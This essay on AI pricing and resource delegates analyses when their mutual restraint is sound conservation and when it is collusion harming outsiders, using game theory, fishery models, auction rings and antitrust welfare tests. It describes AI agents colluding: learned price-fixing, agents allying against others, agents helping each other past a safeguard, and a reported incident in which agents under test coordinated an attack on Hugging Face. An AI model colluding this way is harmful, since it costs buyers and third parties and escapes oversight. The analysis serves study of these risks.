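# When conditional cooperation among AI delegates becomes collusion against third parties

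## Background: delegates, conditional cooperation and the people left out

Conditional cooperation means holding back only as long as others do. People and firms practise it, and the AI agents that now make decisions for them can too. It is a common remedy when users share a resource that each has reason to overuse. Among sellers who should be competing, the same behaviour keeps prices up at customers' expense, and economists call it collusion.

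Suppose several firms fish the same lake, and each lets an AI agent decide how much to catch. Each agent does better by taking more, because its firm keeps all the money from the fish it lands but shares the benefit of those left to breed. If every agent takes more, the stock collapses. They can avoid this if each limits its catch as long as the others do, but such cooperation does not happen by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong, describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation whose settings include a shared lake. Even the best of the 15 language models tested in GovSim kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

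Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each use an AI agent to set prices. If one agent cut its price by a cent, it would win most of the other's customers, but the other would then cut its price too, and both stations would soon be selling near cost. If each agent keeps its price high for as long as the other does, both stations earn more and drivers pay more. German petrol stations widely adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. We cannot tell from the margins alone how the software raised them.

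The firms in these examples are principals, the people or organisations for whom an agent acts, and the agents are their delegates. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which each principal has one delegate and the delegates make all the decisions. The participants are the delegates whose mutual restraint is at issue, together with their principals. Everyone else the restraint affects is an outsider, such as the drivers, or the seller in an auction where the bidders all keep their bids low. In the lake example, the people who buy fish are outsiders. They pay more this season if the boats land less, though without the limit there might be no fish to buy in five years.

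### How repeated dealings sustain restraint

The lake is a commons problem, in which each user of a shared resource gains by using more, but all lose when all do. The petrol stations face much the same incentives, with price cuts taking the place of large catches. Game theorists simplify both to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome.

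That is the position when the players meet once. If they meet repeatedly with no known end, today's choice can affect how the other player behaves tomorrow. (If both know which round is the last, neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first.) Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes inviting game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated game. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won, and it won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. A harsher strategy, permanent retaliation or "grim trigger", cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects.

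Under both strategies, an immediate gain from defecting leads to a later loss. A station that undercuts its rival wins customers today, but from tomorrow the rival matches its price. Whether this deters undercutting depends on how much the station values later profits. In Axelrod's standard example, when each round is worth 90 per cent of the one before, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player earns 30 points and steady defection earns 14. When each round is worth only 30 per cent of the one before, cooperation earns 4.3 and defection 5.4. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain in long relationships and when the players meet often. For a delegate that can revise its price every few minutes, the next round is worth almost as much as the present one.

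The participants must also be able to tell who has defected. Anyone can read the prices at a petrol station, but a fishing delegate may see only the state of the fish stock, and a bad breeding season looks much like cheating. When information is poor, punishment can begin even though nobody has deviated. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites this result, from the economists Green and Porter, in its discussion of pricing agents. The number of participants also matters. Axelrod's players meet in pairs, so retaliation affects only the defector, but a delegate that overfishes in response to one cheat harms every boat on the lake.

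This reasoning applies whatever the players are cooperating on. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, makes the point in general form. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains that if players care enough about the future, repeated play can sustain a vast range of outcomes, provided that each outcome is feasible and leaves no player worse off than if all the others had conspired against it. A healthy fish stock can meet these conditions, and so can a monopoly price. The conditions don't take drivers into account, because drivers are not players.

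Axelrod recognized that cooperation can harm third parties. His examples include a firm that keeps its prices high because it expects its only large competitor to do the same, and he notes that the theory can also be used to prevent cooperation that the rest of society doesn't want. The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from such a case. Two accomplices who are questioned separately do best as a pair if both stay silent, but the public has good reason to want them to confess.

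Applying the theory in reverse is hard because the same conditions favour both kinds of restraint. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that make collusion easier: a small set of actors who meet repeatedly and can observe one another, clear mutual gains, high barriers to entry, and the means to detect and punish cheating. Fishery managers could use almost the same list to encourage restraint, but these conditions also suit a cartel, a group of firms that coordinate to limit competition among themselves.

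### What outsiders stand to lose

Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay. Total surplus adds together the gains of participants and outsiders. When the petrol stations raise their prices, drivers who still fill up pay more. This lowers consumer surplus but not total surplus, because the stations gain what these drivers lose. Other drivers give up the trip. They lose its benefit and the stations earn nothing from them, so total surplus falls too.

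How much of the harm is of each kind depends on how buyers respond to prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) models buyers who purchase the same amount at any price up to a ceiling. In that market even a monopoly price only moves money from buyers to sellers, so someone who looked only at total surplus would see no harm.

Gains and losses are even harder to add up in a fishery, because how much the participants hold back from catching now changes how much there is to sell later. Fish buyers may lose in the first year but be better off overall after a decade.

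### Competing definitions of collusion

In the broad sense, collusion is cooperation at the expense of outsiders among parties expected to compete. Narrower definitions also require an agreement, secrecy or punishment of defectors, and people in different professions can mean different things by the word without noticing at first.

Economists understand collusion mainly as a scheme of reward and punishment. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines it as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. The competitive level is the price that would prevail without coordination, which can still be above cost. High prices alone are not collusion under this definition, since a government price floor would also produce them. The punishment must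 also be credible, meaning that it would be in the firms' interest to carry it out when the time came. Computer scientists use the term more loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, applies "algorithmic collusion" to any prices above the competitive level, and cites the argument that such prices harm consumers whatever rules produce them.

Under competition law, whether collusion is illegal depends on whether there was an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts have come to interpret as agreements to limit competition. Article 101(1) of the EU's governing treaty explicitly covers agreements and "concerted practices". American judges speak of a "meeting of minds", but they nearly always want evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington concludes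 that collusion, as economists understand it, is legal and that only certain ways of arriving at it are illegal.

Economists and lawyers use different terms for the same conduct, and Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) try to clear up the confusion in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*. If two petrol stations keep prices high by reading each other's signs, without ever talking, economists call it "tacit collusion" and lawyers call it "tacit coordination". If the owners talk once to set up the arrangement and then keep it going without talking again, economists call it "explicit collusion", while lawyers would probably call it "tacit agreement".

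Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI agents can work together for principals with different aims, define collusion more widely. Hammond and colleagues give the ordinary meaning as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and then define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation" between AI systems. This definition doesn't require intent, which is hard to ascribe to software. The agents don't need to be rivals either, so two agents with the same goal that help each other past a safeguard are colluding in this sense. The definition leaves open who must find the cooperation unwanted; fish buyers, for example, might not want the catch limit.

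An example from Harrington shows how much the definitions differ. Two online booksellers sell the same titles. Each manager, unaware that the other is doing the same, installs software that tries out pricing rules and keeps those that raise profit. Profits dip, then prices climb and settle well above their old level. Neither manager understands why. Suppose both programs have learned to charge the high price if the two sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If one seller undercuts the other, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price.

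Suppose instead that one program draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival, while the other learns which prices earn most against that distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that these two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium with prices close to the monopoly level, although neither strategy contains a threat.

| Definition | Both programs punish undercutting | One program never reacts, the other adapts to it |
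|---|---|---|
| Economic: a scheme of reward and punishment | Collusion | No collusion |
| Legal: an agreement | No violation without evidence of an agreement | No violation without evidence of an agreement |
| Cooperative AI: unwanted cooperation | Collusion | Unclear; it depends on whether the two are cooperating at all |

The last column is in dispute, though the customers of the two bookshops overpay whichever view is right. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to cover cases without threats. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion needs at least two complicit parties and that this market has only one. Hartline argues that the adaptive seller responds to a fixed pattern of prices as any competent seller would, and that only the other seller is behaving non-competitively.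 Hartline still wants regulators to deal with that other seller, but admits that manipulation may be hard to tell from naive pricing in practice.

### Faithful delegates and bad joint outcomes

These problems could arise even if every delegate served its principal well. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the case with a game in which two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent cares mostly about the overall quality, as the public does, but gets a small bonus for being the one that chose lower. If both choose 7, either can gain by dropping to 6. The other then does better at 5, and so on, until the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. This happens even though the agents' aims are close to the public's, and with more quality levels the difference can be made as small as desired. The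 same game fits two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups' interests conflict only slightly.

In a related result, Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every delegate shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays without error, the game's only equilibrium can leave the principals much worse off than they could have been. The paper separates problems of control, where a delegate fails to act as its principal would wish, from problems of cooperation, where delegates act as their principals wish but still interfere with each other. For example, two driverless cars might both take the faster road and jam it.

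This is an argument for teaching delegates to cooperate in the fishery, but against it for the petrol stations. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, a downward spiral ruins the service, but customers rely on the same kind of spiral when it lowers prices. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in a footnote that people generally want firms to compete on price, and that cooperation between pricing algorithms is a problem in its own right. Sourbut and colleagues measure success by the average welfare of the principals. By that measure, two delegates that hold the monopoly price for their firms have solved both the control problem and the cooperation problem.

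## Working out who gains and who pays

Two delegates can raise their principals' earnings by the same amount whether they are preventing overfishing or running a cartel. A small game shows why. Two participants each choose a quantity q, and each earns q(12 − Q), where Q is the sum of their quantities. A participant who chooses a larger q earns the rate 12 − Q on more units but lowers that rate for both.

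### One game, two readings

Suppose first that each participant acts alone. If the other chooses 4, a participant earns q(8 − q), which is largest at q = 4. Both choosing 4 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. Each earns 4 × 4 = 16. We call this outcome the independent benchmark and compare any restraint against it.

Together the two earn Q(12 − Q), which is largest at Q = 6. If each holds back to 3, each earns 3 × 6 = 18. But each can earn more by cheating. If its partner chooses 3, a participant earns q(9 − q), which is largest at q = 4.5. It then earns 20.25, and its partner's earnings drop to 13.5.

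In repeated play the participants can sustain restraint with grim trigger, here a switch to 4 for ever once anyone defects. Whether the threat is strong enough depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff in the next round is worth as a fraction of the same payoff now. Continued restraint is worth 18/(1 − δ). A defector gets 20.25 at once and 16 in every later round, which is worth 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives the condition for restraint:

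18 ≥ 20.25(1 − δ) + 16δ

This holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. With ten participants, the threshold rises to about 0.75, because each gets only a tenth of the joint earnings and can triple that amount for one round by defecting.

The same arithmetic applies whatever q stands for. Let q be a fishing firm's effort, measured in boat-days. Each boat-day lands 12 − Q units of fish, because boats working the same water thin out the stock for one another. The lake supplies a tiny part of a world market, so the price stays at 1 however much these firms catch. For simplicity, effort costs nothing. Restraint cuts the firms' total effort from 8 boat-days to 6 and raises their catch from 8 × 4 = 32 units to 6 × 6 = 36. Buyers pay the same price as before and can still buy as much as they like, so their consumer surplus does not change. Restraint therefore raises the firms' combined profit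 by 4 without making anyone else worse off.

Now let q be the output of a firm that makes some product at no cost. The two firms can sell everything they make at a price of 12 − Q. Economists call this a Cournot oligopoly, a market in which a few sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts. Restraint cuts output from 8 to 6 and raises the price from 4 to 6. Consumer surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price, Q²/2, so it falls from 32 to 18. The firms gain 4, the same as the fishing firms, but their customers lose 14.

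Most of that 14 goes to the firms. Buyers pay 2 more on each of the 6 units they still purchase, which transfers 12 to the firms. The other 2 is the benefit buyers would have had from the 2 units that the firms no longer make. The firms would have earned 8 on those units, so they gain only 4 overall. Total surplus falls from 64 to 54.

### Why participants' payoffs cannot separate the cases

A rule might decide whether to allow or forbid restraint based only on what the participants can choose and what each earns from every combination of choices. Such a rule must give the fishery and the oligopoly the same verdict, because both have the same payoff formula, q(12 − Q). It therefore either allows a cartel that costs buyers 14 or forbids a catch limit that harms nobody. Anyone who thinks the two cases deserve different verdicts must reject every rule of this kind.

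Further calculation does not help, because everything calculated from the payoffs is also the same in both cases. That includes the Nash equilibrium, the joint optimum, the temptation to defect and the threshold of 9/17. It also includes the choice that each participant would like both to make, which is what a universalization rule recommends when only the participants count. Watching the participants play would not help either. Suppose both choose 3 for a hundred rounds, then one chooses 4.5, and both choose 4 from then on. This pattern is evidence of reward and punishment, the core of Harrington's definition of collusion, but it could occur in either case.

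The two cases match because they share a mathematical structure, not because of the numbers chosen. *Joint Production Games and Share Functions* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) studies a class of games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total of all players' choices. The class includes Cournot oligopoly and the use of an open-access resource. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) gives a single payoff formula that covers both. Each participant puts in effort, pays for it, and receives a share of total revenue equal to its share of total effort. If the catch per unit of effort falls as total effort grows, the formula describes a commons such as a fishery. If each unit of effort produces one unit of output and the price falls as output grows, it describes an oligopoly.

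Real fisheries and real markets seldom have identical payoffs, and a well-informed delegate might guess from the details which one it was in. But that guess would rely on knowledge of the world beyond the participants' payoffs. A program that learns only from its own profit, like the ones in Harrington's bookshop example, would receive the same numbers from a fishery and a market with identical payoffs, so it could not learn to tell them apart.

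### Real costs and effects that work through prices

The missing information is where the participants' losses go when restraint breaks down. If both participants start at 3 and one moves to 4, the rate drops from 6 to 5. The one that moved earns 20, a gain of 2, and the other earns 15, a loss of 3. These figures are the same under both readings.

When one firm in the fishery works harder, it lands 2 more units and its neighbour lands 3 fewer, so the total catch falls from 36 to 35. The total falls because, as Roemer (2019) explains in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, each additional hour that one person fishes makes everyone's labour on the lake less productive. This is a real external cost, because the extra effort uses up something of value that no payment between the parties could restore.

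In the oligopoly, the neighbour loses 3 because the price of its 3 units has fallen by 1 each, and the people who buy those units save the same 3. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality. Buyers as a whole save 1 on each of the 6 units already on sale and gain another 0.5 from the seventh, for a total of 6.5. Across all buyers and sellers, the defection produces a net gain of 5.5.

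Sellers have no reason of their own to care which kind of effect they face. *Geometry of Cournot-Nash Equilibrium with Application to Commons and Anticommons* attributes oligopolists' dependence on one another to externalities among producers, and therefore treats oligopoly as a commons problem. This describes the sellers' position accurately. A high price is like a stock of fish in that each seller depletes it by selling more, and all of them would gain if everyone held back. The difference is that buyers benefit when sellers sell more and the price falls.

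One can classify a new case by checking whether anyone would gain what each participant would lose if the others stopped holding back. Restraint harms customers if they would have gained it through lower prices, and prevents waste if nobody would have gained it. Many cases involve both kinds of loss, so the same restraint can harm customers while also preventing waste.

### A network whose other users gain

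The same payoff formula appears in computer networks, where restraint can help outsiders. Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari (2011), in *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues*, study users who each decide how fast to send packets of data to a single server that handles them in order of arrival. If the server can handle 12 packets a second and the users together send Q, a packet spends an average of 1/(12 − Q) seconds waiting and being processed. Each user wants to send a lot but also wants short delays, so the model defines a user's payoff as their sending rate, q, divided by the delay, which gives q(12 − Q). Yamamoto (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks*, explicitly identifies this queueing game as a Cournot game.

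With two users, restraint cuts traffic from 8 packets a second to 6, and the average delay drops from a quarter of a second to a sixth. A third person who occasionally sends a message over the same link, adding too little traffic to affect the total, would also wait a third less, without joining the agreement or giving anything up. The participants' gain is 4, the same as in the fishery and the cartel.

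An assessment that covers only the third person on the link would leave out other outsiders, who might be affected differently. If the two delegates send video to paying customers, those customers now receive 6 packets a second instead of 8, though each arrives sooner. Whether they are better off depends on how much they mind a blurred picture compared with a late one.

The gain from restraint also grows with the number of users. For two users, the best joint outcome is 9/8 as good as the one they reach acting separately, and for ten it is about three times as good. Gai and colleagues propose a way to capture most of this gain without asking users to watch one another, in which the server drops packets at random and drops more of them as total traffic rises. They proved that if the drop rate rises linearly, selfish users settle into a single equilibrium, which the operator can bring as close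 to the joint optimum as it likes. A cruder version, which drops everything once traffic passes a threshold, works less well because it allows infinitely many equilibria, including some in which one user sends nothing. In a commons like this one, restraint can therefore come from the server's rules as well as from conditional cooperation among delegates.

### A fishery whose price responds to the catch

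The first fishery was simple because its catch could not affect the price. If the lake supplies most of the fish in its region, catching fewer fish affects both the stock and the price, so the commons problem and the cartel problem arise together.

Let S be the stock of fish as a share of what the lake would hold if nobody fished. The stock grows by S(1 − S) a year, slowly when there are few fish to breed and slowly again when the lake is nearly full. Fishing effort E lands a catch of E × S. In a steady state the catch equals the growth, so ES = S(1 − S), which means that S = 1 − E. The yearly catch is therefore

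H = E(1 − E)

More effort raises the catch until E reaches 0.5. Beyond that point, the stock is so depleted that more effort lowers the catch. Kotchen and Salant derive the same kind of curve from a more general version of these assumptions.

Suppose the price is 1.8 − 5H and each unit of effort costs 0.2. The fishers' profit is the price times the catch, minus 0.2E. Consumer surplus is again the area of a triangle, 2.5H².

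If many boats have access and none holds back, effort rises until no profit is left. This happens at E = 0.8, where the catch is 0.16, the price is 1, and revenue of 0.16 just covers costs. Effort is at the efficient level when the cost of a little more equals what buyers would pay for the fish it adds. An extra unit of effort adds 1 − 2E to the catch, so the efficient level satisfies (1.8 − 5H)(1 − 2E) = 0.2, which happens near E = 0.35. Fishers who maximize their joint profit also count the fall in price on all the fish they were already selling, so their condition is (1.8 − 10H)(1 − 2E) = 0.2, and they stop near E = 0.18.

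| | Effort | Catch | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained use | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Largest catch | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.194 |
| Efficient point | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Joint-profit point | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.121 | 0.054 | 0.175 |

The fishers hold back more in each successive row of the table. From 0.8 down to 0.5, the stock recovers, the catch grows and the price falls, so fishers and buyers both gain. From 0.5 down to 0.35, buyers begin to lose because less fish is on sale, but the fishers' savings and extra earnings together exceed the buyers' loss. From 0.35 down to 0.18, the fishers gain another 0.040 and the buyers lose 0.075. The fishers' profit rises throughout, so they can't tell from their accounts where conservation ends and a cartel begins.

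Total surplus at the joint-profit point is 0.175, far above the 0.064 under unrestrained use, but buyers are worse off than when the lake was badly overfished. Whether delegates may go that far depends on whether the right measure is total surplus or the effect on buyers. At E = 0.2, the fishers' profit is already 0.120 and buyers are no worse off than under unrestrained use. Reducing E further to 0.18, the joint-profit point, adds less than 0.001 to profit but takes about 0.010 from buyers.

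The catch is 0.16 and the price is 1 at both E = 0.2 and E = 0.8, so a regulator who saw only the fish market could not tell a lake with strict limits from one close to ruin. The difference is in the stock, which is at 80 per cent of its natural level when E = 0.2 and 20 per cent when E = 0.8.

Kotchen and Salant find a similar contrast when a tax or regulation raises everyone's costs and all the participants cut back. In a heavily overfished commons, cutting back can increase the catch, and profits can rise even if the government keeps all the tax. If the price responds to the catch, it falls, and buyers gain as well. (The result requires revenue to fall as effort grows, but at a slowing rate.) When the same formula describes an oligopoly, sellers can also profit from a tax that makes them all cut back, but output falls, the price rises and buyers lose.

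The same conflict arises in deciding how many boats to allow. *The Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons* (Mason and Polasky, 1997) finds that adding firms to a shared fishery raises costs but lowers prices, so welfare could rise or fall. Putting the whole resource under one firm is best only in special circumstances. *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation* (Mason and Phillips, 1997) reports on experimental markets with two to five "firms" and concludes that there should be more firms when they cooperate more. A fishery whose users restrain one another well can support more users, and the extra competition protects buyers.

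Real fisheries show that restraint by sellers can either help or hurt their buyers. Many coastal countries sell foreign fleets the right to fish in their waters. Nine Pacific island countries, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, sell tuna fishing rights as a bloc under a shared cap, while African countries sell theirs separately. *A fish cartel for Africa* (Englander and Costello, 2023) models this trade to estimate the effects of a bloc in each place. The selling countries are the participants, and the foreign fleets are the outsiders.

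In the African simulation, a bloc would cut the catch it sold to foreign fleets by 29 per cent and raise the fee per ton by 19 per cent. The sellers' profit would rise by 23 per cent and the fleets' would fall by 16 per cent. Together they would be 4 per cent worse off. The bloc would resemble an ordinary cartel, except that it would also increase the amount of fish in the water by 16 per cent. The 4 per cent loss excludes the value of the extra fish to local fishers and others, and Englander and Costello think a full count would probably show a net gain.

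For the Pacific, they ran the model the other way and removed the existing bloc. The stock of fish fell by 52 per cent, the sellers' profit by 41 per cent, the fleets' profit by 19 per cent and total surplus by 27 per cent. The fleets therefore do better buying from a cartel than from competing sellers, and even pay a slightly lower fee. This is because fleets with access agreements take 65 per cent of the catch in these Pacific waters, against 21 per cent in African ones, so when the Pacific bloc sells less access, the stock recovers enough to make up for it. These results come from simulations that hold the price of fish fixed, so they don't show how people who eat tuna would fare.

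### A bidding ring that only moves money

In the oligopoly, restraint hurt buyers and also prevented trades that would have benefited both sides. Collusion at an auction can harm an outsider without reducing the total gains from trade.

Two bidders want an item that is worth 100 to one and 80 to the other. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and sets a reserve of 20, the lowest price it will accept. If the two compete, each does best by bidding what the item is worth to it, so the first bids 100 and the second bids 80. The first wins, pays the seller 80, and is 20 better off.

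Suppose the two form a ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete. The second stays away and the first wins at the reserve price of 20. The bidders' combined gain rises from 20 to 80, and the seller's receipts fall from 80 to 20. The ring has moved 60 from the seller to the bidders. The item still goes to the person who values it most, so total surplus is unchanged.

Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, interviewed ring members and auctioneers who fight rings, and worked out that a ring gains only if it includes the two bidders with the highest values. If an independent bidder in this example valued the item at 90, the price would be 90 with or without the ring. If that bidder valued it at 50, the ring would pay 50 and gain 30 instead of 60.

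A ring must also find out which member values the item most, and members might lie about their values. In Graham and Marshall's solution, the members report their values to an organizer before the sale, and only the member with the highest value bids seriously. In the example, the winner pays the seller 20 and then pays the organizer 60, the difference between that price and the second member's value. It pays 80 in all, as it would in open competition, so it has no more reason to lie than it would there. The organizer uses this money to pay every member a fixed amount, set so that the organizer breaks even on average.

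This collusion needs no threats or repeated dealings. *Bidder collusion*, a paper that compares types of auction, explains that a ring member at a second-price auction gains nothing by breaking ranks. The bidder who values the item at 80 could break the agreement and bid, but its partner is still bidding 100, so it could win only by paying more than the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the ring's bidder has to bid low to gain anything, and its partner can then win by bidding slightly more. The second-price ring has no equivalent of the 9/17 threshold in the quantity game, so two delegates could sustain the arrangement in a single sale.

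Total surplus stays the same only because the reserve stays at 20 and the bidder who values the item most wins. Sellers who suspect a ring raise their reserves, and Graham and Marshall show that the best reserve rises with the size of the ring. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and each of two bidders is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 100. The seller's best reserve is 50 against independent bidders, but about 58 against a ring of both, which will never pay more than the reserve. The higher reserve raises the chance that the item goes unsold from 25 to 33 per cent, and each unsold item is a lost sale that would have benefited both buyer and seller.

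A real ring can also harm bidders outside it. Asker (2010), in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, examined more than 1,700 of the private auctions that a ring of stamp dealers held among themselves in the 1990s. Asker found that a ring's internal rules can cause items to go to bidders who value them less. For example, if a member's share of the spoils grows with its bid in the private auction, it has reason to bid more than the item is worth to it, and the ring may then outbid an independent dealer who values the item more. In the stamp auctions, the harm to bidders outside the ring was of the same order of magnitude as the harm to sellers, so counting only the sellers' losses would have missed a large part of the damage.

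## Choosing a criterion

A catch limit cannot be distinguished from a cartel by the participants' payoffs, so a test for acceptable restraint must depend on the effects on outsiders or on how the participants behave. At least six tests are plausible, and they give different results for the same cases. Most compare the restraint with a benchmark, which here is the independent benchmark unless stated otherwise.

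### Adding up everyone's gains

The total-surplus test allows restraint if it raises the combined gains of participants and outsiders. The winners could then compensate the losers and still be better off, a condition economists call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. The winners may never actually compensate the losers, but Farrell and Katz (2006) note in *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust* that if officials always chose the larger total, people would on average be as well off as possible. Someone who lost from one decision might gain from the next.

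The test works well on the two simplest cases. The catch limit on the small lake, whose fish sell at a fixed world price, raises the total by 4, and the two-seller cartel lowers it by 10. But the bidding ring only moves money, which leaves the total unchanged, so the test gives no reason for or against it. The regional fishers' cartel also passes when the alternative is unrestrained use. The fishers gain enough to repay the buyers' loss twelve times, but the test doesn't require them to compensate the buyers.

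### Making sure outsiders do not lose

The no-harm test allows restraint if outsiders are no worse off than under the benchmark. It is attractive because nobody has to decide how large a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. It allows the limit on the small lake and forbids the two-seller cartel, the bidding ring and the regional cartel.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues use much the same idea to define collusion between AI agents in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. As Rose, Cullen and colleagues explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), agents collude if at least two of them do better than they would under a reference set of strategies and at least one victim does worse. This is "weak" collusion, and it is "strong" if the agents' strategies and the reference strategies are both Nash equilibria. The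 definition doesn't require secrecy or intention, because the victim loses just as much without them.

The victims of collusion can be other users of the same commons. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies the definition to a game in which four agents collect apples beside a river. Apples grow faster when someone cleans the river, and an agent can zap a neighbour to freeze it for five steps. Two agents can agree not to zap each other and leave the cleaning to the other two, who can still be zapped. If all four joined the truce, no player would be left outside it.

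Rose and colleagues object that the definition requires knowing what each agent wants, when it is unclear whether language models have consistent wants. They would let an outside party, such as a platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. They also point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the agents was worse off, and Hugging Face was outside the test, just as drivers are outside the game between petrol stations. To use the definition in such cases, one must first add the outsiders to the game and work out their gains and losses.

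The no-harm test also lets participants keep the whole gain. At an effort of 0.2 on the regional lake, the fishers' profit rises, but buyers are no better off than under unrestrained use.

### Total surplus or consumer surplus?

When buyers are the only outsiders, the no-harm test amounts to what competition economists call a consumer surplus standard. They have argued for decades, mostly about mergers, over whether to use it or a total surplus standard. The choice can decide a case. Farrell and Katz cite a Canadian merger of propane suppliers. The court apparently thought it should approve the merger under a total surplus standard but block it under a consumer surplus standard.

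Kaplow (2011), in *On the Choice of Welfare Standards in Competition Law*, uses an example to argue for total surplus. A rule that maximizes total surplus gives consumers 10 and producers 10, while a rule that maximizes consumer surplus gives consumers 12 and producers 2. The second rule looks fairer because consumers are on average less wealthy than the owners of firms, but both groups do better if the government chooses the first rule, taxes producers an extra 5 and gives the money to consumers. Consumers then have 15 and producers have 5, which is 3 more for each group than under the second rule. Taxing the rich discourages work, but Kaplow argues that taking the same amount from them through competition policy discourages it just as much and also shrinks the total.

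This depends on the government actually making the transfer. Pittman (2007), in *Consumer Surplus as the Appropriate Standard for Antitrust Enforcement*, objects that the compensation principle "does not pay the rent". The sums can be large. Pittman had estimated that a proposed merger of two American railways in the 1980s would transfer two to five times as much money from customers to the railways as it would waste. Most such transfers go from poorer people to richer ones, since the wealthiest 1 per cent of American families held over a third of the country's net worth in 2004 and the bottom half held 2.5 per cent. Even Williamson, whose 1968 paper is the usual authority for total surplus, warned that such transfers can cause social discontent, which is itself harmful.

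Kaplow accepts that owners are richer on average but expects governments to adjust taxes to the overall distribution of income, so tax changes would tend to cancel out any extra help from competition policy. Farrell and Katz add that consumer surplus is a crude way to help the poor, giving the example of a merger between makers of expensive fountain pens. The measure counts rich and poor buyers equally, and it includes people's interests as shoppers but not as workers or shareholders.

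Farrell and Katz nevertheless separate the goal from the rule that officials apply. They think total surplus is the right goal, but that a consumer surplus rule might sometimes achieve more of it. They take this argument from the economist Bruce Lyons, who observed that firms choose the most profitable plan the rule permits. On the regional lake, if fishers may do anything that raises total surplus above its level under unrestrained use, they choose an effort of 0.18, and total surplus is 0.175. If they must also leave buyers no worse off, they choose 0.2, and total surplus is 0.184. Protecting buyers produces the larger total here, though Farrell and Katz show that it can produce the smaller one when other options are available.

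A compromise is to count profit at a discount. Pittman describes a method Ross and Winter used in Canada, where they found the weight on profit at which the decision would change and then considered whether that weight was reasonable. To justify the two-seller cartel, a unit of profit would have to count for 3.5 units of consumer surplus. The bidding ring breaks even at a weight of 1. A weight of 0.08 is enough to justify the regional cartel over unrestrained use, so even someone who cared very little about the fishers' profit would approve it.

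Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024) reject surplus measures altogether. In *Antitrust's Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot*, they argue that these measures are inconsistent and biased towards the wealthy. What people are willing to pay depends partly on how much money they have, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent need. Esposito and Pessina defend consumer surplus in *How the Consumer Welfare Standard Solves the Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma*, arguing that people who sell in one market buy in many others.

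The arguments about rich and poor are of limited use for judging delegates. They don't settle the case of the bidding ring, because the seller could be a village museum or a billionaire. Lyons's point applies better, because a delegate that maximizes profit will also go as far as its rule allows.

### A share for outsiders, and no unnecessary restraint

The fair-share test requires that outsiders receive some of the gain and that no less restrictive arrangement could achieve the gain. EU competition law has a version of this test in Article 101(3).

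The requirement to avoid unnecessary restraint is useful when participants bundle a good arrangement with a bad one. Suppose the regional fishers agree on a catch limit and a minimum price. The limit alone is enough to rebuild the stock, so the minimum price fails the test even if buyers are better off under the whole package. The same reasoning rules out the regional cartel, because a limit at an effort of 0.57 would produce slightly more total surplus than the fishers' choice of 0.18, and buyers would get 0.150 instead of 0.054.

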